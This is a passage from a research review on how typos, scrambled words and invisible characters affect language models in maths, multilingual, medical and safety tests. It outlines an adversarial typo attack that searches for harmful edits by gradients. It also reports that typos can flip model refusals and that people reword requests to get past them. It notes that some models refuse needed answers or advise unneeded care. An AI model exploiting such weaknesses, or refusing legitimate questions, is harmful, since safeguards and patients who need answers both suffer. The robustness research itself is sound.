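Unlike BERT, generative models can also write out a corrected version of the text and then work from that. Zhuo and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to sort its own answers into three groups: those that first reproduced the clean problem correctly, those that reproduced it with errors, and those that went straight to the solution.

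With 30% of the words shuffled, the model rewrote nearly every problem, and 86.0% of its answers began with a version of the problem that counted as correct. With 30% typos, the figure was 67.3%. Faulty versions nearly always led to wrong answers. In one example, the model turned the problem about the robe into one about a robot and coloured balls, and solved that instead.

The sorting is unreliable for badly damaged text. With typos in every word, 16.2% of answers began with a version graded as correct, but only about 3% of those answers were right, compared with 94% on the original problems. Many of the versions graded as correct must have contained errors that the automatic grader missed.

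Some problems may have been easier to read, which would improve both the rewriting and the answers, so a link between the two doesn't show that rewriting helped. Zhuo and colleagues tested whether it did by telling Qwen3-30B either to rewrite the problem or not to.

| Damage | No instruction | Told to rewrite | Told not to rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% typos | 48.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| 50% typos | 29.5% | 25.3% | 28.1% |
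| 30% shuffled | 71.6% | 76.0% | 68.8% |
| 70% shuffled | 51.3% | 51.8% | 43.1% |
| All shuffled | 40.7% | 34.5% | 35.0% |

When 30% to 70% of the words were shuffled, the model scored 7 to 9 points higher if told to rewrite than if told not to. The paper also reports a benefit with 30% typos, but a difference of 1.1 points on about 1,300 problems could easily be chance. With heavier typos, the model did slightly worse when told to rewrite, perhaps because it worked from a wrong reconstruction.

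The gains were larger for invisible characters. When an invisible character followed each visible one, Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0% if the prompt mentioned the invisible characters and asked the model to remove them, and to 78.8% if the prompt included a worked example. For Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding figures were 10.0%, 16.2% and 50.8%. Part of the gain may come from the model being told what is wrong with the text rather than from writing the text out.

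Without such help, Qwen3-30B solved 93% of the problems it rewrote correctly, 28% of those it rewrote with errors and 33% of those it didn't rewrite. Zhuo and colleagues combine the first two groups and report 49.6% with rewriting and 33% without. The separate figures show no advantage from rewriting unless the rewrite was correct.

When Qwen3-30B rewrites "the" from three letters separated by invisible characters, it outputs "the" as a single token instead of copying the letters one by one. The network must therefore have identified the word before writing it, so rewriting can't be how the model recovers individual words.

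### Recovering a word from its letters or its context

A model can identify a damaged word from its letters, as in "beuatiful", or from its context, as a reader can guess the missing word in "she drank a cup of ___". Often it needs both. "Left" and "felt" have the same letters, so a model that receives "tfle" in a maths problem has to use the context to choose between them.

The GSM8K results suggest that large models can recover many scrambled words from their letters alone. DeepSeek in reasoning mode still solved 90.4% of the problems when all eligible words were scrambled, which left hardly any intact words to supply context. However, each word the model recovers becomes context for the others. A cleaner test would show the same damaged word alone and in a sentence, and compare both with the sentence with that word left blank.

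Researchers have also looked for the recovery process inside the models. A generative model passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and in each layer, attention lets a token's vector draw on the vectors for earlier tokens. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, cut clean text into single characters and found that they could read the original whole words from the models' internal vectors. When they blocked attention between letters of the same word in the early layers, the models recovered fewer words and did substantially worse on the task. Because the researchers intervened, this result is good evidence that the models need these links between letters.

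Evidence from misspelled text is less direct. In *Word Form Matters* (2025), models attended considerably to scrambled words from the first layer, and this attention grew with the degree of scrambling. Two of the three models tested have only 1 and 3 billion weights. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) locates neurons associated with typos. In Gemma 2, many are in the early layers, where models appear to assemble tokens into words. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, more are in the late layers, where models prepare the next token. All the models also have many in the middle layers, which draw on the wider context. These locations suggest that models use both letters and context, and that how they do so differs between model families.

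Jain and colleagues followed this ability through the training of OLMo-2 7B. They gave the model a passage twice, first in unusual tokens and then in normal ones, with a note that the two texts were identical. They measured how surprising the model found each token of the second copy:

surprisal = −ln P(token | everything before it).

The average loss was about 2.5 without the first copy and 0.06 with it, which corresponds to a typical probability for the correct next token of about 8% and 94%, respectively. The model could match the unusual tokens to the normal ones almost perfectly. It lacked this ability early in training and developed it gradually, although the training text was always split into tokens in the normal way.

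The match is only partial inside the network. Jain and colleagues compared the model's vector for the last token of a normal prompt with its vector when the same prompt was misspelled or split into different tokens. During training, the gap shrank in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The last layer's vector determines the next token, so differences there can change the answer.

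Chan and colleagues studied a much smaller model, the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights. They replaced or reordered 30% of the tokens in a text and then restored one attention head at a time, an attention head being one of the 144 units that carry information between tokens in this model. To restore a head, they gave it the output that it had produced on the clean text. They measured how much of the damage this repaired:

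recovery = (error on damaged text − error after the repair) ÷ (error on damaged text − error on clean text).

For example, if the error is 4 on clean text, 9 on damaged text and 8 after the repair, the recovery is 20%. Recovery was highest for heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to. The correlation between copying and recovery was 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for reordered ones. Chan and colleagues caution that these heads may just have more influence in general. The experiment also replaced or reordered whole tokens, so it is weak evidence of how a model reads a misspelled word.

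None of these studies shows the full process in a model as large as those that did best in the GSM8K test. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that models tolerate shuffling because they represent nearby positions in similar ways, which lets attention treat the letters of a word as a group, but they did not test this. They also found attention heads in Qwen3-14B that focus on visible characters and mostly skip invisible ones. However, they measured this with three invisible characters after each visible one, and the model solved only 0.3% of the problems in that condition, so such heads are not enough on their own.

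### Random damage and the worst case

Pruthi and colleagues' attack turned 49% of BERT's correct answers on film reviews into errors by editing one chosen letter in each review. Qwen3-30B lost a similar share of its accuracy on GSM8K only after four edits in each of 30% of the words. In the larger models, accuracy falls gradually as random damage accumulates.

Generative models have not clearly outgrown the earlier weakness. Pruthi and colleagues searched for the most harmful letter change, while Zhuo and colleagues chose their edits without looking for harmful ones. BERT also coped well with the random misspellings in FLUKE, and when Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for harmful character changes, they fooled Llama 2 about as often as BERT.

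Making more random edits to a problem is no substitute for searching for an edit that makes the model fail. A problem with 40 eligible words of five letters each has 40 × 6 × 26 = 6,240 possible one-letter insertions. If ten of them would make the model fail, trying one at random has a 0.16% chance of finding a failure, while a complete search always finds one. A test with dozens of random edits per problem measures how well the model handles heavily damaged text, but it can still miss a single letter that would change the model's answer on nearly clean text.

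Chan and colleagues measured this gap in a small model, GPT-2, by replacing whole tokens. With up to 30% of the tokens replaced, its average prediction error was 11.03 for chosen replacements and 8.52 for random ones. Part of the difference may come from the improbability of the replacements themselves, which the measure appears to include. But chosen replacements also changed GPT-2's internal vectors and the text it went on to generate more than random ones did. The result for generated text held in all six models tested, none of which has more than about 1.5 billion weights, but the comparison of internal vectors covers only the smallest GPT-2.

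*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) describes an attack that searches for typos in reasoning problems that push a model towards the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." That reply is only a target for the search, and the aim is to make the model reason wrongly while the text still looks natural. The attack permits only errors that people commonly make at a keyboard, and leaves out scrambled words and number-for-letter spellings even though these might do more harm. Its results therefore can't be compared directly with those for the four-edit typos, but unlike random corruption, it tests whether a few plausible typos in harmful positions are enough to cause wrong reasoning.

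## Ordinary typing errors across languages and tasks

Everyday typos are much milder than scrambled words, and usually come from hitting a neighbouring key or missing a letter. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open generative models with MulTypo, a program they wrote that imitates these typos in 12 languages using only random edits.

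### How MulTypo makes a typo

The tester sets a typo rate, and the program multiplies it by the number of words in the text to get the number of typos. It adds them one at a time, making three random choices for each:

1. **The word.** The chance of picking a word is proportional to the square root of its length, because people make more errors in longer words. After each typo, the program halves that word's weight, which spreads the errors out.
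2. **The position.** The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, with the weights rising evenly in between. People rarely mistype the start of a word.
3. **The kind of error.** The program picks one of the four in the table.

| Error | Probability | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 28.25% | The next key to the left or right replaces the letter | ideas → ideaa |
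| Deletion | 28.25% | One letter goes missing | colorless → coorless |
| Transposition | 28.25% | Two adjacent letters typed with different hands change places | furiously → furioulsy |
| Insertion | 15.25% | A letter from a neighbouring key follows the correct one | green → greenm |

MulTypo takes the neighbouring keys from a database of keyboard layouts for each language. It does not change numbers, whether written as digits or as words such as "three" and "million", because a typo in a number could change the correct answer.

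### One sentence, step by step

One of the study's examples is "Colorless green ideas smell furiously". At a typo rate of 40%, this five-word sentence gets two typos. Each word is weighted by the square root of its length, so the nine-letter words have a weight of √9 = 3 and the five-letter words √5 ≈ 2.24, for a total of 12.71. Each nine-letter word therefore has a 23.6% chance of getting the first typo, and each five-letter word has a 17.6% chance.

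Suppose the program picks the word "furiously". The position weights add up to 1.2, and the "s" has a weight of 0.171, so it has a 14.3% chance of being picked. If the program picks the "s" and a transposition, it can swap the "s" with the "l", because the left hand types "s" and the right hand types "l". The word becomes "furioulsy". The program would reject a swap of "l" and "y", because the right hand types both, and would try another kind of error in the same word.

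The weight of "furiously" now falls to 1.5, so it has a 13.4% chance of a second typo. Suppose the program next picks "ideas" and replaces its last letter. The keys beside "s" are "a" and "d", so the result might be "Colorless green ideaa smell furioulsy".

### Do the typos look natural?

Zhao and colleagues had at least 15 people per language judge whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a simpler program that made the same four kinds of error but ignored the keyboard layout. In English, people judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the simpler program's. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where it scored 6.0 and the simpler program 6.6.

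Two thirds of the sentences had a typo rate of 40% or 70%, and people found these less natural than the sentences with a lower rate. The test is therefore better evidence that MulTypo's kinds of error are natural than that its higher typo rates are. The evidence is also weaker for Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, where more than half of the judges had only a basic command of the language.

A second check used real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. On maths problems in four languages, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B scored 53.8% with MulTypo's errors and 53.3% with Wikipedia's at a 10% error rate. At a 70% rate, the scores were 38.8% and 16.4%. In Zhao and colleagues' figures, MulTypo did the least harm in 12 of 15 comparisons, although they describe its effect as generally between those of the simpler program and the Wikipedia errors. MulTypo may therefore understate the harm from real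 errors at high rates, although the Wikipedia collection also includes some words replaced by others with a different meaning.

### Which tasks lose most

The 18 models come from three families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, and have between 1 and 13 billion weights. Half are base models, which have only been through pretraining, and half are the instruction-tuned versions, which developers trained further to follow instructions. The models did five tasks:

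- **XNLI**, textual entailment
- **Belebele**, multiple-choice questions about a passage
- **MMMLU**, a translated version of MMLU
- **MGSM**, grade-school maths problems translated from GSM8K
- **Flores200**, translation to and from English

The prompts normally included three solved examples. Typos could appear in passages, questions and answer options, but not in the instructions.

At a 10% typo rate, Qwen's average accuracy on entailment hardly changed, but on Belebele it fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Its average accuracy on maths fell from around 40% on clean text to around 27% at a 70% typo rate. OLMo, trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 points on entailment even at 70%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring reasoning are the most vulnerable.

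Guessing explains part of this pattern. Entailment has three labels, so random guessing scores about 33%, but it almost never solves a maths problem. As the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, Gemma 3 4B's score fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on entailment and from 53.8% to 38.8% on maths. Allowing for guessing, heavy typos did more damage on entailment, where the model lost 56% of its margin over guessing, than on maths, where it lost 28% of its score.

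The maths answers were also capped at 200 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions and lowered the clean scores. To test harder problems, Zhao and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, in each of five languages. Accuracy generally fell as the typo rate rose, with larger losses in Bengali and Russian at high rates. With 60 problems, each answer is worth 1.7 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

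### Larger models lose a smaller share

The next table covers the instruction-tuned models at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages. The clean scores and points lost are calculated from the published scores and percentage losses.

| Model | Clean score | Score with typos | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 23.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
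| Gemma 3 12B | 61.4 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.7 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 38.5 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.9 | 5.7% |

Zhao and colleagues say that larger models are somewhat more robust, but that size does not guarantee robustness. Both statements fit the results. The largest Gemma model lost about as many points as the smallest, but its clean score was more than twice as high, so it lost a much smaller share of it. OLMo shows the same pattern, but Qwen does not. As with the reworded MMLU questions, the comparison probably makes the smallest models look more robust than they are, because their clean scores are closer to chance.

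*LANTERN* (2026), another test of open models, also found that larger models are not necessarily more robust to typos. Typos steadily lowered accuracy on MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. *LANTERN* attributes this to the difficulty of the questions, though the models may have been close to guessing even without typos.

### Instruction tuning and solved examples

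Instruction-tuned models were more accurate than base models on clean text, but they often lost at least as many points to typos. The tuned Gemma models, for example, fell from about 48% to 33% on maths at a 40% typo rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may make models more brittle because it uses mostly clean prompts. However, tuned models also have more correct answers to lose, so although the results show that tuning doesn't remove the weakness, they don't show that it makes models more brittle.

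Solved examples didn't narrow the gap between clean and misspelled text much either, although increasing their number from zero to three raised the Gemma and Qwen models' scores.

### Languages and scripts

The table shows the share of its clean score that each family lost at a 10% typo rate. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
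| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Typos generally harmed performance less in languages that use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text. Gemma and OLMo had large losses in Russian, however, even though it has plenty of text. English was the most robust language for Gemma and OLMo, but only fifth of the eight for Qwen. The tasks compared also differ between languages, because Greek had no maths problems and Bengali had no entailment items.

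Translation gives a better-matched comparison. Models translating from English were more robust to typos than models translating into English. Because the typos are in the source text, this again suggests that models handle misspelled English better than misspelled text in many other languages.

MulTypo doesn't cover scripts in which several keystrokes combine into one character. A Korean syllable block contains two or more letters, called jamo, so a slip can turn one valid syllable into another or break the block apart. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) added typing errors to the questions in a Korean exam benchmark and tested four open models. At the highest error rate, a model with 7.8 billion parameters lost up to 10 points of accuracy, and swapped jamo hurt it more than its 2.4-billion-parameter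 counterpart. Missing spaces had almost no effect, although they were involved in 43.5% of real keyboard errors in a large Korean collection. An average that counts each type of error equally would therefore overstate the harm from everyday Korean typing.

Japanese writers usually type sounds in Roman letters, which software converts into Japanese characters. If someone types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation), the software produces a meaningless string. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested 11 open models on 384 multiple-choice questions with a typo rate of 10%. Swapped and mistaken keystrokes consistently lowered accuracy. Choosing the wrong word with the same pronunciation did little harm, perhaps because the rest of the question made the intended word clear.

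### Searching for the harmful typo

The attack in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, called the Adversarial Typo Attack, searches for harmful typos instead. It dates from 2024, and its targets were models of that time. It can hit a neighbouring key, double a letter, omit one or add a space. For each edit, it takes these steps:

1. It uses gradients to find the words that most affect the probability of a target reply, a refusal to answer.
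2. It makes a batch of altered questions, each with a random typo in one of those words.
3. It computes the loss for each version, L = −log P(target reply | altered question), and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

The attack repeats this for up to eight edits. It needs gradients, so the researchers ran it directly only on open models with up to 8.5 billion parameters. They then tested larger and closed models on the questions they had altered by attacking Mistral 7B. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

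| Model | Clean | 1 edit | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, direct attack | 43.7% | 38.6% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 7B, direct attack | 39.9% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Vicuna 33B, transfer | 38.2% | 35.3% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, transfer | 68.5% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), transfer | 72% | 68% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4, transfer | 88% | 87% | 84% | 81% |

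Random typos of the same kinds lowered Mistral's accuracy to 39.2%, while four typos chosen by a search lowered it to 27.1%. Across GSM8K and two other benchmarks, random typos lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 points and searched typos by 11.9. Most of the damage therefore came from the search, as it did with BERT.

The edits transferred well to the larger open models and ChatGPT, but much less to GPT-4. The researchers conclude that typos hardly affect a model whose comprehension is close to a person's, but transfer tests can't establish that, because nobody searched for typos that would fool GPT-4 itself. Even so, eight transferred typos lowered its score by 7 points on a 100-question GSM8K test.

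Some of the edits are also more than harmless typos. In a question about the price of beef jerky, the attack changed "jerky" to "jer kg", adding a unit of weight. The researchers call the typos imperceptible but report no test of whether readers notice them.

### Closed models in 2026

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with random typos. In 10% of the words, they either replaced one character with one from a neighbouring key or swapped it with the character beside it. The tasks were GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense, BoolQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The closed models answered 100 items from each. The table gives average accuracy, with the strongest of four small open models for comparison.

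| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 was more accurate than GPT-4o on clean text, but typos lowered both models' accuracy by about the same amount when GPT-5.4 didn't reason first. With high reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage from typos. On PIQA, however, reasoning halved the loss from neighbouring-key typos, from 16 points to 8.

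The program that added typos in this test did not protect numbers, so it could also change the problem. If it swaps the digits of "15", the correct answer may change, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Among maths problems that the open models had solved on clean text, swaps caused errors in 77% of cases when they involved a number and 33% otherwise.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, kept numbers free of typos and found much smaller losses. They tested five open models on six benchmarks. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 4.2 points with neighbouring-key errors and 1.9 with swaps. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words were misspelled, then fell. Making three edits to each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as making one edit to each of 50%, which suggests that models can recover many lightly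 misspelled words more easily than a few badly misspelled ones.

Keeping typos out of numbers probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the four open models scored at about chance on PIQA when 30% of the words had typos, though PIQA seldom depends on numbers. The typos may also have affected instructions or answer labels, which would make the test harder than one that alters only the question.

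The two studies also disagree about reasoning. Hu and colleagues report that letting a model reason recovers almost all of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors. Reasoning also helped the open models in Zhuo and colleagues' test when 30% of the words had typos. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite result, but it was tested on 400 items, and the 5.7-point gap between the two reasoning settings is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

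Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller closed model from Google, also did worse with Lee and Lee's Korean typos. Broken or altered syllables again did more harm than missing spaces. Both tests of closed models used random edits. Most of the detailed evidence on task, language and size still comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion weights.

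## Imperfect wording in health questions and safety tests

A typo in a benchmark question can cause at most one wrong answer, but in a message to a medical chatbot it could affect whether a patient sees a doctor, and in a safety test it could determine whether the model refuses a dangerous request. Researchers have tested both the medical and safety cases, mostly with random edits.

### Damaged words and missing words

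In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi and colleagues (2026) asked how much imperfect input harms models on health tasks, which kind does the most harm, and whether it matters if the damaged words are medical terms. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an encoder classifier for medical text. All three models labelled the sentiment of tweets and sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. GPT and Llama also answered questions about patients' notes. Each task had 1,000 test items.

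A program altered the texts at three levels of severity by misspelling words, replacing them with words that sound alike ("heel" for "heal"), or removing them. The removed words were nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which carry most of a sentence's information. In one example, a question about a patient's "scleral icterus and overall quality of life" was cut to "scleral and overall quality of".

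In the paper's main result, scores changed by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons. But these comparisons include the same answers several times, because each classification test was scored four ways and each question-answering test three ways. There were only 72 distinct combinations of model, task, alteration and level, or 24 for each kind of alteration.

| Alteration | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
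|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words did significantly more harm than the other two alterations, which did about equal harm. Part of the gap between removal and sound-alikes comes from the design, since the program removed up to 50% of the words but replaced at most 30% with sound-alikes. The main reason is probably that a misspelling like "diabtes" keeps most of the word's letters, whereas a removed word can only be inferred from the context, which may fit several diseases.

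A lower score after words are removed does not always mean the model is at fault. Joshi and colleagues told the generative models to justify their answers and to say so if they could not. When half the important words are missing, saying that it can't justify an answer may be a model's best response, although a scoring program would probably mark it wrong. Real patients also leave out information. According to Live Science, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that chatbots helped people make medical decisions no better than an internet search did, partly because people didn't always ask the right questions.

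Some of the higher scores are misleading too. One abstract described cancer of the gallbladder, and its official label was "digestive system disease". The model answered "neoplasm" (a tumour), which was medically reasonable but counted as an error. When the program damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", it removed the evidence for "neoplasm", so the model gave the official label and its score rose.

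Typos and sound-alike words usually leave the evidence in a question intact, but some change it. Changing one letter turns "ileum", part of the intestine, into "ilium", part of the hip bone. A good model should change its answer when the evidence changes in this way. *LLM Sensitivity Evaluation Framework for Clinical Diagnosis* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering key medical facts, and found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and three other models did not respond to the changes reliably enough.

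On the two classification tasks, BlueBERT's scores stayed within 5% of the original in 61% of comparisons and never fell by more than half. Llama's stayed within 5% in 47%, and GPT's stayed within 5% or rose in 50%. GPT accounted for 12 of the 15 falls of more than half. However, BlueBERT had trained on thousands of examples of each task, whereas the generative models had only five in the prompt. The results for medical terms were less clear, though scores tended to fall as medical words made up a larger share of the altered words.

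### Typos and tone in patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether medically irrelevant details change a model's advice. They used 147 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors answer the public, and 61 questions from cancer patients, with medical summaries written by GPT-4. (Elsewhere the paper gives a total of 225, not 208.) They excluded cases in which the patient's sex matters medically.

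The researchers altered each message in nine ways. A program added typos by inserting or replacing letters at 3% of positions, as in "gshould" for "should". Other changes added spaces, put the text in capitals or lower case, or replaced full stops with exclamation marks. Llama 3 8B, a small generative model, rewrote messages to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the wording more uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or more colourful ("wow", "really").

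GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered the messages. For each answer, the researchers recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician in person, or to get a test, referral or other medical resource. The models' advice varied somewhat even when the message stayed the same, so the researchers also reran the unaltered messages and subtracted that variation.

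The table covers advice to manage at home, averaged over the four models. The figures are percentage points above the variation between runs. The last column includes only patients who, according to clinicians, needed more care.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly advised less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
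| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as most other edits, but did not clearly shift it in one direction. The advice moved 1.0 point towards less care, which is within the range of chance. The increase in wrong advice to stay at home was small but statistically significant. For advice about seeing a clinician, typos changed 3.1% more answers and shifted the advice 1.9 points towards less care. The results for tone, gender and formatting therefore support the paper's broad conclusion that such changes reduce care more strongly than the results for typos do.

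A second test measured how often the models found the right diagnosis in 1,333 written cases. Typos lowered accuracy by 7.0 points when the model read the case directly and by 6.5 points when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns. Exclamation marks also lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and capital letters by 7 to 8. Such different edits had surprisingly similar effects, so something common to all the altered runs may explain part of the loss.

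### Differences between groups of patients

Most of the edits changed the models' advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and made the models wrongly leave out a visit more often for women. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but women were more likely to be wrongly told to stay at home. When the message contained extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men.

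The researchers also removed all signs of gender from the messages and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The models' advice again differed between the patients they took for women and those they took for men. If other features of the writing affect both the guess and the advice, removing gender from a message may not remove the difference in treatment.

These gaps are based on few patients. Clinicians labeled 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the forum cases, or roughly 137 in all. If half of those patients were women, a 7-point gap in errors would be about five women. Each patient has answers from four models in three runs, but repeated answers about the same people provide little evidence about other patients.

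Gourabathina and colleagues use typos and extra spaces to simulate patients with limited English or little experience with computers. These edits are a weak substitute for messages from those patients. Someone learning English is more likely to choose the wrong word or tense than to type "gshould", and may also leave out a symptom they can't name. The experiment shows that models react to irregular text, but it doesn't measure how much worse the models' advice is for people with limited English.

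### How a stable average can hide harm

In the test of patients' messages, overall accuracy did not change, even though wrong advice to accept less care became more common. To see how this can happen, suppose 1,000 patients write to a chatbot, 100 of them need to see a doctor, and 30 of those 100 make many typos.

| Patients | Number | Correct advice, clean text | Correct advice, with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
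| Can manage at home | 900 | 810 (90%) | 819 (91%) |
| Need a doctor, few typos | 70 | 63 (90%) | 60 (86%) |
| Need a doctor, many typos | 30 | 27 (90%) | 15 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 894 (89.4%) |

Overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, but the number of patients who need a doctor and aren't told to see one rises from 10 to 25, and 15 of those 25 make many typos. The model now recommends staying at home slightly more often, and the additional correct answers for the large group who should stay at home offset most of the new errors.

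To find such a shift, a tester has to report each kind of error separately for each group, and the groups have to be large enough. With only 30 patients, an observed accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 33% to 67%.

### Would doctors change their advice too?

An anxious or emphatic tone may convey medical information, since a patient who sounds more alarmed may be in more pain. If doctors also change their advice in response to it, the model's change may be reasonable. Two further studies by some of the same researchers asked people the same questions, but neither included typos.

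*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. Changes in the patient's gender and the writing style affected the models' advice more than the students'. The students changed their advice more than the models did when they read a case as an AI-written conversation or summary instead of the original description.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians. It took the majority advice of three physicians on each unaltered case as correct. GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate on these cases, and physicians 90.5%. When the cases used colourful language, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

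The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the change. This removes many cases in which the rewriting may have altered the medical facts. Averaged over the changes in gender and tone, accuracy still fell for all five models:

- MedGemma-27B: 1.3 points
- Llama-3.3-70B: 3.5 points
- GPT-4o: 3.6 points
- Qwen2.5-32B: 13.0 points
- DeepSeek-R1-32B: 14.2 points

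The physicians' own accuracy changed little, rising by 0.8 points, largely because the researchers had selected cases on which the physicians agreed with their earlier advice. The comparison is therefore more useful for checking the models than for measuring how consistent doctors are. It is also limited to models from 2025 or earlier.

The errors in this study were mostly in the opposite direction from those in *The Medium is the Message*. Most of the models recommended unnecessary visits and tests more often than physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. The two studies used different models and different ways of asking for advice, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the direction. Caution with clean text doesn't show that a model is safe, so developers have to measure the direction of errors for each model and use.

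### Typos in safety tests

Developers train many generative models to refuse harmful requests, and testers check this with lists of such requests, usually spelled correctly. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, gave several open models harmful requests with typos, paraphrases and other everyday variations. The changes turned some refusals into unsafe answers and some unsafe answers into refusals.

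The paper's abstract doesn't define an unsafe answer, and it doesn't report what share of answers were unsafe before the changes or how large the effect was. The finding is therefore evidence that innocent variations can affect refusals, but it doesn't show how often they do or whether they make models more dangerous overall. The paper's keywords include "Safety Flip Rates", which presumably measure how often an answer switches between safe and unsafe.

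As with reworded benchmark questions, small changes in wording can flip many answers in a safety test without changing the overall score. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 50 of 1,000 dangerous requests. If typos turn 30 of those answers into refusals and 30 refusals into unsafe answers, the unsafe share stays at 5%, but 8% of the requests get an unsafe answer in at least one version. People sometimes reword requests to get past a refusal, so a refusal of one wording is weak evidence that the model will refuse others.

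Some changes in a model's answers may be due to chance rather than typos, so the tester needs to subtract the variation between repeated runs, as Gourabathina and colleagues did with medical advice. The tester also needs to separate refusals from misunderstandings, because a model that misreads a garbled request and answers a harmless question instead has avoided a dangerous answer without recognising the danger.

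A test with only harmful requests can't detect unnecessary refusals. A parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a small child needs an answer quickly and may well mistype the question. If the typo leads the model to refuse, a test that counts every refusal as safe would score the refusal as a success.

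## What repeated red-teaming must cover from design to retirement

Most of the tests described so far gave altered text to a single model. A deployed chatbot usually contains several models, and its developers keep changing them. Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a system fail, so that its developers can fix the failures or limit the harm. To find failures caused by wording, testers have to cover every part that reads text, and test again when a part changes.

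### The parts that read a message

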